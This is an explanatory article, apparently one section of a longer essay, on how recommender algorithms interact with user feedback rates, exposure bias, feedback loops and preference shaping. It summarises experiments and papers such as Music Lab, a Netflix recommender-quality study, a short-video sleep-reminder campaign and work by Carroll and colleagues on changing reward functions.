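Dai and colleagues consider own-group content, meaning content from people who resemble the user. Users may react more often to people of their own race or political outlook. If the algorithm also shows content more often when it gets more feedback (positive monotonicity in showings), users will see such people more often than their preferences justify, which could contribute to polarisation and echo chambers. Since people react to politics more readily than to science or education, the same algorithm could also show them more political commentary and less of the other two. An algorithm with negative monotonicity would favour education instead.

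The number of reactions matters more for incendiary content because other people can see the reactions. A retweet puts an angry post in front of the retweeter's followers, and an argument in the replies affects everyone who reads it. Creators may notice what gets reactions and make more of it. There is some evidence that hostile posts have high feedback rates. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment in which a browser extension reordered people's X feeds, and reports that people clicked less when their feeds were less toxic.

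Whether these fears are justified depends on which algorithm the platform uses, and the paper's simulations are fairly reassuring about how often items are shown. Dai and colleagues created 100 sets of 100 items, gave each item a random value and feedback rate, and ran three algorithms for 1,000 rounds. The first two were elimination and upper confidence bounds, which always shows the item with the highest plausible value given the data. The third was a variant of EXP3, which gradually shifts probability towards items with lower losses and scales up each observed loss to make up for the losses it didn't observe.

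| Algorithm | Correlation between feedback rate and showings | Correlation between feedback rate and reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | −0.33 | 0.74 |
| Upper confidence bounds | −0.33 | 0.43 |
| EXP3 variant | −0.23 | 0.72 |

All three tended to show items with high feedback rates less often, because they could evaluate those items sooner. A platform running one of them with an aligned objective would probably show users slightly less own-group content than their preferences justified, though it would still collect more reactions to whatever people react to most.

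The EXP3 variant is less predictable than the averages suggest. In a test with two items, a higher feedback rate led to fewer showings when the first item had a loss of 0.9 and the second 0.1, but to more showings when the losses were swapped. A designer using an algorithm like this could not predict the direction of the bias without knowing which content is better, which is what the platform is trying to find out.

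### Experiments on own-group content

The best evidence that feedback rates differ between groups comes from *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023). The paper argues that people favour their own group more when they act automatically than when they have time to think, so algorithms should be more biased when they are trained on quick reactions.

In the first experiment, 981 Americans chose four films to watch from a list of recommendations. The reviews were real, but the researchers randomly assigned them names that suggested the recommender's race and gender. To vary time pressure, they gave some participants 15 minutes and a slow clock, and others five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. Participants with 15 minutes chose 17.8% of the films that out-group members recommended, and were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the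 recommender belonged to their own group. Under time pressure, the difference was 3.1 points.

A second experiment with 753 white men did not replicate the result. The own-group advantage was 0.8 points without time pressure and 0.5 points with it, and neither was statistically significant.

Agan and colleagues then trained two algorithms to predict which films people would choose, one on rushed choices and the other on unrushed choices. They tested both on the same held-out participants. The table gives the number of places by which each algorithm ranked own-group recommendations above the others.

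| Training data | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrushed choices | 1 | 1.9 |
| Rushed choices | 2.7 | 3.3 |

The algorithms from the second experiment were clearly biased, even though the choices they learned from were not. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over similar people and films, which removes much of the random variation in individual choices and makes a small group difference easier to detect. Ranking can also turn a slight difference in predicted clicks into a gap of several places. This explanation is plausible, but an algorithm will also learn a pattern that arose by chance in its training data and apply it to everyone. The result shows that such an algorithm can treat groups differently, but it is weaker evidence that the participants did so.

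Agan (2025) has registered a larger replication, also called *Automating Automaticity*, with two groups of 1,600 white men. To vary time pressure, the study gives one group five minutes and the other one minute. Even with the larger sample, the minimum detectable effect is 2.1 percentage points, larger than the 1.7-point difference between rushed and unrushed choices in the first experiment.

The same researchers audited Facebook. Interviewers watched 662 American users share their screens, recorded the apparent race of whoever wrote each of the first 60 posts in the News Feed, and asked users how much they wanted to see each post. Among posts that users wanted equally, Facebook ranked those by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher on average. In India, where the researchers compared Hindus and Muslims among 200 users, the difference was 1.11 places. They detected no difference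 in either country for "People You May Know", which suggests new friends. Users reported thinking more carefully when choosing friends than when reacting to posts, as the theory requires, but the two systems differ in many other ways.

For 104 of the American users, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts each person had reacted to. Own-group posts made up 44.7% of the ten posts people most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the ten they had reacted to. If those first ten posts are typical of what people had been seeing, people were about 1.5 times as likely to react to an own-group post as to an out-group post. This is a rough estimate, but it supports the model's premise that people react more often to their own group's posts without wanting to see them more.

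### What the audit says about the theorem

Dai and colleagues describe this research as evidence that their framework applies to real platforms. It supports their premise that feedback rates differ across content, but it does not test their theorem, because the algorithms studied rank content by predicted behaviour and do not optimize for users' utility.

Suppose a user would rate two posts 8 out of 10, one from their own group and one from another group, but reacts to the first 15% of the time and to the second 10% of the time. A system that ranks by predicted reactions puts the own-group post first, because it treats a lack of reaction as evidence against a post. The platform in the model would eventually learn that both posts are worth 8, though it would take longer for the second. Facebook's bias could therefore be an ordinary misreading of behaviour, like the overweighting of replies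 on X, in which case an aligned target would remove it.

At these feedback rates, the model could be biased toward or against showing the own-group post. If both posts were worse than another option, repeating each post until it got a reaction would show the own-group post a third less often than the other before rejecting it. Using growing blocks would show the own-group post more often, but only by about 5% per selection. Nobody has measured exposure on a platform that pursues utility directly, so the size of the effect outside the model is unknown.

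### Whether the target was ever fully aligned

A sceptic can still object that a target which ignores echo chambers and hostile replies was never fully aligned. However "aligned" is defined, the practical question is whether accounting for these harms in the target would solve the problem.

The critic is right that correcting the platform's target would sometimes prevent this kind of harm. Suppose each reaction to an incendiary post worsens other people's experience by 0.5. If the post's feedback rate is 0.5, the platform can add the expected harm of 0.25 to the post's loss. A post with a loss of 0.3 then has a loss of 0.55, which is higher than a harmless post's loss of 0.4. A no-regret algorithm that pursued the corrected target would learn to avoid the incendiary post, and its guarantee would then cover the harm to others as well as the user's own utility.

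Polarisation is harder to include because it depends on the mix of content. A post by someone who agrees with the user may do no harm in a varied feed but some harm in a feed full of similar posts, so no fixed number for each post can represent its harm. Regret also compares the algorithm with the best single item, not with a varied feed. A platform could set a target for whole feeds, but that would be a different and harder learning problem, and the guarantees above would not automatically apply.

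Feedback rates could also decide which items people see when several are almost equally good. Suppose two posts have losses of 0.300 and 0.301. Showing the worse one in all of 100,000 rounds adds only 100 to regret. Many bandit algorithms have regret guarantees that grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, which is about 316 here, so they could show either post the whole time and still meet the guarantee. A more accurate measure of utility would hardly change this. On a large platform with many similar posts, this may be the most common case. Predicting the platform's effects would then require knowing how it learns as well as its objective.

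### Whether the effect would last

A more technical objection is that the platform eventually stops showing inferior items. In the example, a platform that repeats an item until it gets a reaction shows the inferior item 1,000 times in a million rounds, or 0.1% of the time. Over 100 million rounds, the share would fall to about 0.001%, even allowing for the extra evidence needed to eliminate an item in longer runs. If content and preferences stay the same, differences in how often clearly inferior items are shown become negligible. The objection does not apply to reactions to the best item, which keep differing as long as the platform runs.

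The model also describes a single user, but no platform shows one person the same post 1,000 times. Each "item" is better read as a type of content, such as posts from one source or on one topic, or the single user as many similar users. Either way, the learning period could be long. If 100 types of content each needed 500 showings, learning about all of them would take 50,000 showings, or more than five months for someone who sees 300 posts a day.

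Real content does not stay the same for that long. *Mortal Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chakrabarti, Kumar and colleagues, 2008) studies advertisements that expire and are replaced by new ones. It proves that an algorithm's regret per round can never fall to zero in this setting, because the algorithm has to keep exploring. If the quality of new items is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each item expires with probability p after every round, the average reward cannot exceed (1 − √p)/(1 − p). When items last 100 rounds on average, this limit is about 0.91, so even the best algorithm loses about 9% of the reward it would get by always showing a perfect item. When they last 10,000 rounds, it loses about 1%.

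*Ballooning Multi-Armed Bandits*, by Ghalme, Dhamal and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion for a setting where new items keep arriving and old ones stay. It proves that if the best item is equally likely to arrive at any time, no algorithm can make regret grow more slowly than the number of rounds. These results are relevant beyond advertising, since models with expiring items have proved very useful for recommending news articles, according to *Reducing Exploration of Dying Arms in Mortal Bandits*.

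None of this research includes feedback rates, so applying it here is an inference. If new content forces a platform to keep learning, the uneven exposure that comes with learning should continue, with each new batch of posts having its own trial period. Posts' short lives might make the problem worse. A post that disappears after 500 showings produces about 50 reactions at a feedback rate of 0.1 and 250 at a rate of 0.5. If judging a post takes 100 reactions, the post with the lower rate may disappear before anyone finds out how good it was.

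Inferior items also fade away only if the feedback on them is accurate. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) simulates two options with average rewards of 0.4 and 0.6, but reweights the feedback on each option according to how often the algorithm has already chosen it. Several standard algorithms, including upper confidence bounds and EXP3, then have regret that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so they can go on choosing the worse option indefinitely. Recommenders that learn from data they helped to create may have a similar problem.

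### What designers could measure besides regret

Designers usually judge a learning algorithm by its total reward, which, as *Design Experiments to Compare Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* (2026) points out, they can observe directly. The paper's examples of an item's value are the probability of a purchase and the click-through rate, so in practice the "reward" is often engagement. Platforms can just as easily count how often an item is shown and how often users react to it, and dividing reactions by showings gives an estimate of its feedback rate. A platform could therefore check whether items with higher feedback rates get more exposure than other items of similar value.

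Dai and colleagues recommend that platforms identify which kinds of content have high feedback rates, decide which direction of monotonicity they want, and track it alongside utility. A platform may want reactions to rise with the feedback rate for posts that start constructive discussions, but prefer balance or the reverse for incendiary posts. The paper's procedures treat all content alike, so they cannot yet set a different direction for each kind of content.

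A correlation between feedback rates and showings could arise for other reasons, such as better posts tending to draw more reactions. To test for monotonicity itself, a platform could pick some posts at random and withhold half of the reactions to them from the learning algorithm. This would halve the feedback rate in the algorithm's data without changing the posts or how people saw them. If those posts then got more showings than the rest, the algorithm favors posts with less feedback; if they got fewer, it favors posts with more. The test would cause little disruption, because the platform would need to withhold data on only a small share of posts.

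It would not show whether the reactions fairly measured what people wanted. For that, Agan and colleagues suggest asking a small sample of users how much they want to see particular posts, and training a model to predict the gap between their answers and their clicks for each kind of content. The platform can then use the predicted gap to correct its rankings for everyone, without deciding in advance which groups might be at a disadvantage or recording who belongs to them. If surveys are impractical, it can estimate the correction from the gap between more and less automatic behaviours, the same comparison that *The Inversion Problem* recommends. This assumes that the same bias affects both kinds of behaviour but is weaker in the less automatic ones.

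## When a recommender learns from data it helped to create

A platform learns little about whether a user likes an item if they don't react to it, and nothing if it never shows them the item. When the records contain no reaction, the user may have disliked the item or never seen it. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call this problem exposure bias. What the user saw depended on the recommender's earlier estimates, so a wrong estimate can prevent the platform from collecting the data that would correct it. This can happen even if the platform interprets every reaction correctly and the user's tastes never change.

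### How an early error can last

Suppose a user enjoys 60% of the items in category A and 50% of those in category B. The recommender's only goal is the user's enjoyment, and it measures without error whether the user enjoyed each item it showed. It has plenty of data on B and correctly estimates the rate for B at 50%. But it has shown only five items from A, and the user happened to enjoy just one, so it estimates the rate for A at 20%.

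If the system always shows whatever looks best, it will show B forever. The user's reactions keep confirming the estimate for B, and no new evidence about A arrives. The user enjoys 50 items in every 100 when they could have enjoyed 60. The company is unlikely to notice, because every prediction the system tests turns out to be accurate.

An overestimate would not last. If the system had put A at 90%, it would have shown A, collected more reactions and brought the estimate down to 60%. An underestimate can persist even if it is smaller than the one in the example. About 32% of users with these tastes would enjoy two or fewer of their first five items from A, which is enough to make A look worse than B.

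The system can correct this by exploring, which means sometimes showing the category that looks worse. If the user enjoys A at the true rate from now on, A's record will match B's after 15 more showings, at 10 items enjoyed out of 20. The table shows how long this takes and what the user loses if the system never stops exploring.

| Share of showings used to explore | Items shown before A draws level | Enjoyed per 100 in the long run if A's true rate is 60% | Enjoyed per 100 in the long run if A's true rate is 20% |
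|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 50 | 50 |
| 5% | About 300 | 59.5 | 48.5 |
| 20% | About 75 | 58 | 44 |

The last column shows what the user loses through exploration if A is no better than it looks, which the system cannot determine in advance. Exploring 5% of the time then loses the user 1.5 enjoyed items in every 100. A designer can reduce this loss by making the system explore less as evidence builds up, as the elimination methods described earlier do. If A is better than it looks, a system that never explores loses the user 10 enjoyed items in every 100 for as long as it runs, so it isn't a no-regret algorithm.

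Real recommenders also use other people's reactions. This makes such errors rarer for users with common tastes but can cause them for users with unusual ones, as in the model of Fedorova and colleagues. De Pasquale and colleagues add that when a system predicts a group's tastes badly, the group gets less relevant recommendations and engages less, so the system collects less data about the people for whom it most needs more.

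### Songs and simulated users

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports the best-known experiment on how earlier choices influence later ones, the Music Lab. In an online market with no personalised recommender, 14,341 people could download songs they didn't know. Some participants saw what earlier participants had chosen and others did not. Stronger social influence made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict. Quality only partly determined success, although the best songs rarely did poorly.

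*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the inversion did not last across the market as a whole. Both experiments show that early popularity, whether accidental or falsified, can affect what many later people choose. These participants could still try an unpopular song, whereas someone whose recommender never shows category A may not know that there is anything to try.

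Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) came closer to the problem of retraining in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes and added ten new items at each step. The users knew fairly well what they would like, but an item's position also affected their choices. They would take the top item over the tenth unless they expected to like the tenth about six times as much. A recommender that treats these choices as evidence of taste alone will attribute to taste choices that its own ranking partly caused.

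Chaney and colleagues measured how alike users' behaviour became by pairing each user with the one the recommender considered most similar, then dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. Some overlap is harmless because people with similar tastes should often choose the same items, so the researchers compared each result with that of an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true utility. When recommenders trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal but soon fell back. When they retrained at every step, all except random selection made users more alike than the ideal did, and the excess kept growing with no matching gain in utility.

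Users who got less utility also tended to have moved closest to their neighbour's behaviour. A system that models someone's tastes badly could produce both effects, so this does not prove that conformity caused the loss. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that reweighting the training data could raise utility and reduce the excess similarity at the same time. Such reweighting usually gives extra weight to reactions that the system's own choices made rare. It could not help the user in the example above, because the recommender has almost no reactions to A to reweight.

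In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) studied a different loop, in which showing a user an item also slightly raises or lowers their interest in it. With 100 items and five shown at a time, every system they tried except random selection soon kept recommending the same five items, and the user's strongest interests narrowed to those five. A system that was given the user's exact current interests, and always showed the items with the highest interest, narrowed faster than standard bandit algorithms, which had to explore. A steady supply of new items slowed the narrowing and, for some algorithms, stopped it.

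These two papers, often cited together, describe different problems. Perfect knowledge of users' tastes would remove the error in the example with categories A and B, but it speeds up the narrowing in the model of Jiang and colleagues, because tastes in that model change. Simulations of this kind are hard to compare. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 15 of them and found that researchers had developed 12 independently. Those on filter bubbles each defined and measured them differently.

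### The diversity paradox

Some studies have found that recommenders increase the variety of what each person consumes while concentrating overall consumption on fewer items. Researchers call this the diversity paradox. This is possible because many people can add the same new items to what they consume.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, argue that the increase in individual variety is an illusion. They took real purchase histories from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening histories from 366 users of the music service Last.fm, then simulated two more years with eight recommenders, mostly retraining each one monthly. They also varied how often people followed a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves, from never to always. They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when someone consumes all their items equally often and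 approaches 1 when a few items dominate.

At the end of the two years, the Last.fm users who relied more on recommendations spread their listening clearly more evenly, while on Amazon the difference was small. But when the researchers followed users over time, individual users' consumption became less even in every condition. They conclude that the feedback loop steadily reduces variety, and that comparing users at a single point in time hides this.

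The conclusion is too strong, because consumption also became more concentrated in the condition where nobody follows recommendations. Some of the decline in diversity must therefore come from how the simulated users choose for themselves. They draw 40% of the items they consider from those they have chosen most often before and another 40% from those most popular with everyone, so a drift towards favourites is not surprising. Finding out what the recommender adds requires comparing people who follow it with people who don't at the same date, a comparison that Barlacchi and colleagues call misleading. The Gini coefficient is also an odd measure of variety here, because it covers only items the person has consumed. Someone who plays only two artists, equally often, scores as perfectly diverse.

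The results for the whole population are more informative because they do change with how much people rely on the recommender. On Amazon, one algorithm raised the Gini coefficient of total purchases from 0.71 when nobody followed it to 0.95 when everybody did. Three of the eight algorithms more than doubled the average overlap between customers. On Last.fm, where far more artists compete for far fewer listeners, overlap never rose by more than about 15%. An older method there, which recommends items similar to a person's past choices, sent more listening to niche artists. The same loop can therefore concentrate demand or spread it, depending on the algorithm and the catalogue.

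### Better predictions at Netflix

An experiment on Netflix found that improving a recommender can widen the range of what people watch. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analysed 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the period.

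The improved system gave hits a smaller share of its recommendations. Concentration, measured by a standard index that sums the squares of each title's share, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. The index is 0.5 if two titles split all the viewing equally and 0.25 if four do. The gains went mainly to moderately popular titles, and the share of the least popular half of the catalogue hardly changed. Subscribers watched for 0.37% longer and played 1.2% more distinct titles.

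Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender falls back on a hit when it has too little data to predict what someone would like best. A better algorithm gets more from the same data, so it uses the fallback less often. Moderately popular titles gain the most, because hits already reach the people who want them and obscure titles still have too few viewers for the improvement to matter much.

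All six researchers worked for Netflix, and the system optimises signs of engagement meant to predict whether people will keep subscribing. The evidence that viewers were better off is modest. They watched 1.3% more titles, by a measure based on viewing time, and gave 0.57% more positive ratings, but the average title they played was no better a match than before, and slightly worse on two of the measures. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the extra plays were more marginal choices, which is plausible because people's later picks were generally weaker than their earlier ones.

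The experiment also did not compare a feedback loop with no loop, since both groups used recommenders built on past viewing. It therefore doesn't contradict Chaney and colleagues, who studied systems that retrain on data their recommendations helped to produce, without accounting for that influence. Loops seem most likely to narrow consumption when a system has little evidence about most items, defaults to whatever is already popular, and rarely tests anything else. Better prediction widens consumption when there is enough evidence about less popular items. It does little for items that almost nobody has seen, which still depend on exploration.

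### The sleep-reminder experiment

Exploration can also happen by accident. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign by one of China's largest short-video platforms, with more than 400 million daily users. For the campaign, 28 celebrities recorded short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform presented the campaign as a way to reduce unhealthy late-night use, and also used it to study how its recommender responds to a small change.

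From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform made a randomly chosen 10% of users more likely to see these videos by adding a small bonus to the videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus ended once a reminder had appeared in a person's feed, so nobody received more than one boosted video. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from this group with 100,000 who had the normal ranking.

The campaign backfired, with late-night use 14.75% higher in the treated group while it ran and overall use 2.18% higher. These are averages for the whole group, but only 18.5% of its members received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others. For people who received one because of the campaign, the estimated increases were about 93% for late-night use and 13.5% for overall use. Overall use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for the next six weeks, then became indistinguishable from normal. Late-night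 use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

### Forced exploration

Luo and colleagues propose an explanation that resembles the example of categories A and B. They suggest that the platform had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content, so it showed them little of it. These users' reactions to the reminder gave the recommender evidence that the normal feed would not have produced, and it changed what it showed them afterwards. The researchers call this forced exploration.

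In their model, θ is the share of celebrity content that would suit the user best, and m₀ is the platform's estimate of θ, which is also the share it shows. New data move the estimate to:

m = (1 − ω)m₀ + ωθ

Here ω is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the data are more informative. Changing the feed has a cost, so the platform does so only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold Δ, that is, if:

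ω|θ − m₀| > Δ

Smaller movements fall in what the paper calls an inaction zone. Suppose θ is 0.6, m₀ is 0.2 and Δ is 0.1. If routine data have an ω of 0.1, the estimate moves by only 0.04 and the feed does not change. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves by 0.2 and the share of celebrity content doubles to 0.4. The bonus can then end without the feed reverting. In the model, people also watch more when the feed is closer to θ.

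Several checks support parts of this account. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. showed no effect, so the bonus seems to have worked only where the platform intended. The campaign also didn't change how long people spent on live streams, which the short-video ranking does not control. It did change the mix of videos in people's feeds, and the change lasted after the campaign ended. Games, anime and sports gained share, while books and cars lost it. Across 38 categories, the ones that had tended to appear in the same feeds as celebrity content gained the most.

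Another test provides much weaker evidence. If the platform was correcting an error, the effect should be largest for people whose tastes it was least sure of. Luo and colleagues expected these to be people who previously had a moderate amount of celebrity content in their feeds. The share of celebrity content did rise most in the middle groups, by 1.1% and 1.7%, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

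### Other explanations

Luo and colleagues tested whether the reminders had worked as advertisements for celebrities and related entertainment. They separated what the system recommended from how often people watched what it recommended. Advertising should have made people keener on celebrity-related categories in particular, but people became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrities. The researchers take this as a sign that the system had also become better at choosing videos within each category. They acknowledge that the reminders may instead have made people feel more attached to the platform in general, though the lack of any change in live streaming counts against this explanation.

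They also argue that persuasion or novelty would have faded soon after the campaign, and that habit would have repeated people's old viewing patterns instead of changing what they saw. The argument about habit is less convincing. A person who stayed up late for a week may go on staying up late, and feeds at 3 a.m. may contain more games and anime than feeds at noon. In that case, the extra late-night use would have partly caused the new mix of videos, not resulted from it. Celebrity content itself also gained only 0.6% in share in the weeks after the campaign, while games gained 3.9%, which does not quite fit the theory.

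The size of the effect is puzzling too. People on this platform see about 400 videos a day, so one reminder was only about one in 3,200 of the videos they saw over the eight days. It can hardly have made the whole week's feed much more enjoyable. Either the recommender responded to people's reactions within days, or something else contributed to the immediate rise. A more direct test would be to show reminders to two groups and leave one group's reactions out of the training data. If late-night use stayed high only in the group whose reactions were used for training, forced exploration would be the likely cause.

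### More use and better matches

The experiment measured engagement, not welfare, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. They did not ask whether people slept less, felt worse or regretted the extra viewing. They say people watched more partly because the platform had become better at finding videos that suited them. In the example of categories A and B, the same kind of correction is a pure gain for the user.

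Better matching is less clearly a gain at 3 a.m. People may have valued the new videos more on reflection, or the videos may merely have been more moreish, in the terms of the two-minds model. The recommender's target was not aligned with user welfare either, since its weights served the company's business goals. Still, the result suggests that a well-meant message can become training data, which the system may then use for a purpose the message was supposed to oppose. A survey asking people the next day whether they were glad they had stayed up would have helped to show whether the better matches were worth the lost sleep.

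## When recommendations change what users want

A platform that explored enough and interpreted every reaction correctly would eventually learn what its users want, as long as they kept wanting the same things. But people's tastes depend partly on what they have already seen. Someone who starts watching a cookery series because nothing else appeals may be a keen cook a year later. Preference shaping is a lasting change like this caused by what the system shows. It makes "the user's utility" ambiguous, because the platform could serve either the old preferences or the new ones.

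### Ten days of news or gossip

Suppose a platform decides each morning whether to show a user news or gossip. At first, the user values a day of news at 10 and a day of gossip at 2. After two days of gossip, they acquire a taste for it and from then on value a day of gossip at 13 and a day of news at 5. The platform knows all this, earns the same either way, and wants to do what is best for the user over ten days.

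A natural approach is to judge each day by the preferences the user holds that day. Ten days of news are then worth 100. Ten days of gossip are worth 2 on each of the first two days and 13 on each of the other eight, for a total of 108, so the platform should show gossip. But ten days of gossip are worth only 20 by the user's starting preferences.

| Who judges | Ten days of news | Ten days of gossip |
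|---|---|---|
| The user as they are on each day | 100 | 108 |
| The user as they were at the start | 100 | 20 |
| The user after acquiring the taste for gossip | 50 | 130 |

Better measurement would not settle the matter, since every number in the table is already correct. The total of 108 also depends on the assumption that a 13 from the changed user represents more enjoyment than a 10 from the original user. Perhaps gossip has made the user more excitable, and they now give a 13 to what they would once have called a 9. Gossip would then be worth 4 + 72, or 76, which is less than the total for news. Economists have long had the same difficulty in comparing different people's utility.

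### Dynamic rewards

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) generalizes this problem. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts repeatedly. The model consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, is the one with the highest expected total reward.

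Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a set of cognitive states, written θ. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how a person evaluates what happens, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Two things then change:

- The system's action a affects the person as well as the world. The probability of what comes next is T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), where s and θ are the present states of the world and the person, and s′ and θ′ are the next ones.
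- Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), so two versions of the same person can score the same event differently.

If one policy is best according to every reward function the user could come to have, the system should follow it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous. The choice between news and gossip is ambiguous because the starting user wants news every day and the changed user wants gossip every day. The designer has to decide whose evaluation counts, because the model doesn't determine the answer even when the system knows everyone's preferences and how they will change.

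Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, whom a system could turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob would hate to become one, so his first exposure to conspiracy theories scores −100. Once he believes in them, he enjoys them, and each later exposure scores 100. A system that maximises the total of his reactions as they occur will therefore expose him if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time implicitly maximise this kind of total, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment.

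### Eight notions of alignment

A designer could try to fix the problem by choosing a different total. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possibilities. The table applies each to the ten-day example, assuming that the user's tastes would have stayed the same without the recommender and that news does not change them.

| Notion of alignment | Whose preferences count | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
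|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's on each day | Gossip | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's at the end, applied to every day | Gossip | Ignores what earlier selves objected to |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start, applied to every day | News | Can lock people into their old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have had on each day without the system | News | Cannot help people to improve on what they would have become anyway |
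| Constrained real-time reward | The user's on each day, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | News | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The user's today, ignoring the future | News | Overlooks long-term costs |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer | Somebody has to decide what is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every self the user could become | A mixture, or no recommendations | Often too cautious |

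A system that judges outcomes by users' starting preferences can still have a reason to change what they want, even though it ignores their new preferences. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it would not make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to write. This changes what he wants, and once he lives as a poet he dislikes it. The assistant keeps him at it anyway, because that life still scores highly under his original preferences.

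A user's initial preferences can also be bad. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system first learns his preferences, it will keep recommending them and steer him back if he begins to have doubts. Retraining the system on his latest preferences may not help, since he may still say he wants more.

ParetoUD, one of two notions that Carroll and colleagues devised, is meant to avoid favoring any one of the selves a person could become. A policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if every one of those selves rates it at least as highly as having no system. Among the policies that pass, the designer discards any that could be improved for one self without making it worse for another.

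Suppose that each version of the news reader would get 6 a day without the recommender, or 60 over the ten days. If the platform shows n days of news and fills the rest with gossip, the starting user scores the ten days at 20 + 8n and the changed user scores them at 130 − 8n. Both totals are at least 60 when n is between 5 and 8, so neither version is worse off than without the recommender. For example, seven days of news give 76 and 74. But if each version could get 9 a day without the recommender, the starting user would need at least nine days of news and the changed user no more than five. No mix would meet both conditions, so the platform would have to recommend nothing.

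The other seven notions can all leave someone worse off than if the system did not exist, as judged by at least one of their possible selves. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward solution, and that designers must either accept very cautious systems or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. They say this applies even to systems built solely for users' welfare. Their examples are small and deliberately difficult, so they prove that each notion can fail but don't show how often it would.

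### Welcome learning and manipulation

If the ten-day example involved a course in music theory instead of gossip, the user might find the first two days tedious, valuing them at 2 each, and then begin to hear things they had never noticed and value each remaining day at 13. The numbers are the same as before, but most people would now want the platform to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues point out that a new story can make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics. The difference between teaching someone and manipulating them may therefore lie in something the reward functions leave out.

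The user's later approval can't be the test, because Bob approves of his conspiracy theories. Requiring their earlier approval is too strict, because people often cannot judge an interest before they have acquired it, and some begin with preferences that are bad for them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that served only those initial preferences would encourage the patterns even if Charlie would later question them.

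How the change came about seems more relevant. A student of music theory can give reasons for their new taste that don't depend on having been fooled, and would probably keep it after learning how the platform had encouraged it. Someone who lost their old interests because the platform hid anything related to them might reject the change on learning this. Whether a person would keep a preference after learning how it formed is a sensible test for an individual case, but a recommender rarely has to lie to mislead someone. It could show a person only accurate reports of burglaries and leave them wrongly convinced that burglary is rising.

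The problem remains if a platform aims for well-being instead of preferences. Well-being is usually measured by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives, and the platform has changed the people who answer. A system could therefore raise the score by lowering their expectations. Objective measures such as hours of sleep are harder to distort in this way, but they cover only part of what makes a life go well.

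Teachers, friends and television schedulers have always changed what people want without anyone demanding a theory of it, so a sceptic could ask why recommenders need one. Carroll and colleagues partly agree. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without having settled whether the self before or after the change should judge it. But a recommender's designers must write down a target, and the system will then search for whatever raises it, which can include making users easier to please.

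### Why planning ahead strengthens the incentive

In the news example, a system that looks only one day ahead always shows news, since 10 is more than 2. News is still ahead over seven days, by 70 to 69, but over eight days gossip leads by 82 to 80. Changing the user's preferences means scoring 16 less than news over the first two days, then 3 more on each day after that.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers a user with two possible reward functions and a system that can permanently switch the user from the first to the second. A system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will always make the switch if the long-run average reward available afterwards is higher than the best available without it. In this example, the average is 13 after the switch and 10 without it. The theorem holds even if the platform has no bad motive and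 the only reward is the user's own evaluation.

A longer planning horizon also makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps. But it can discourage influence that causes harm later. Clickbait may get a click now but eventually make people trust the recommendations less, and a system that plans only one step ahead will ignore that loss of trust. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. So no planning horizon removes every incentive to influence people in unwanted ways.

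### Penalising untrusted changes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested a partial remedy in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They proposed that before platforms release a new recommender, they predict how it would change people's preferences and penalise it for changes the designers had no reason to trust.

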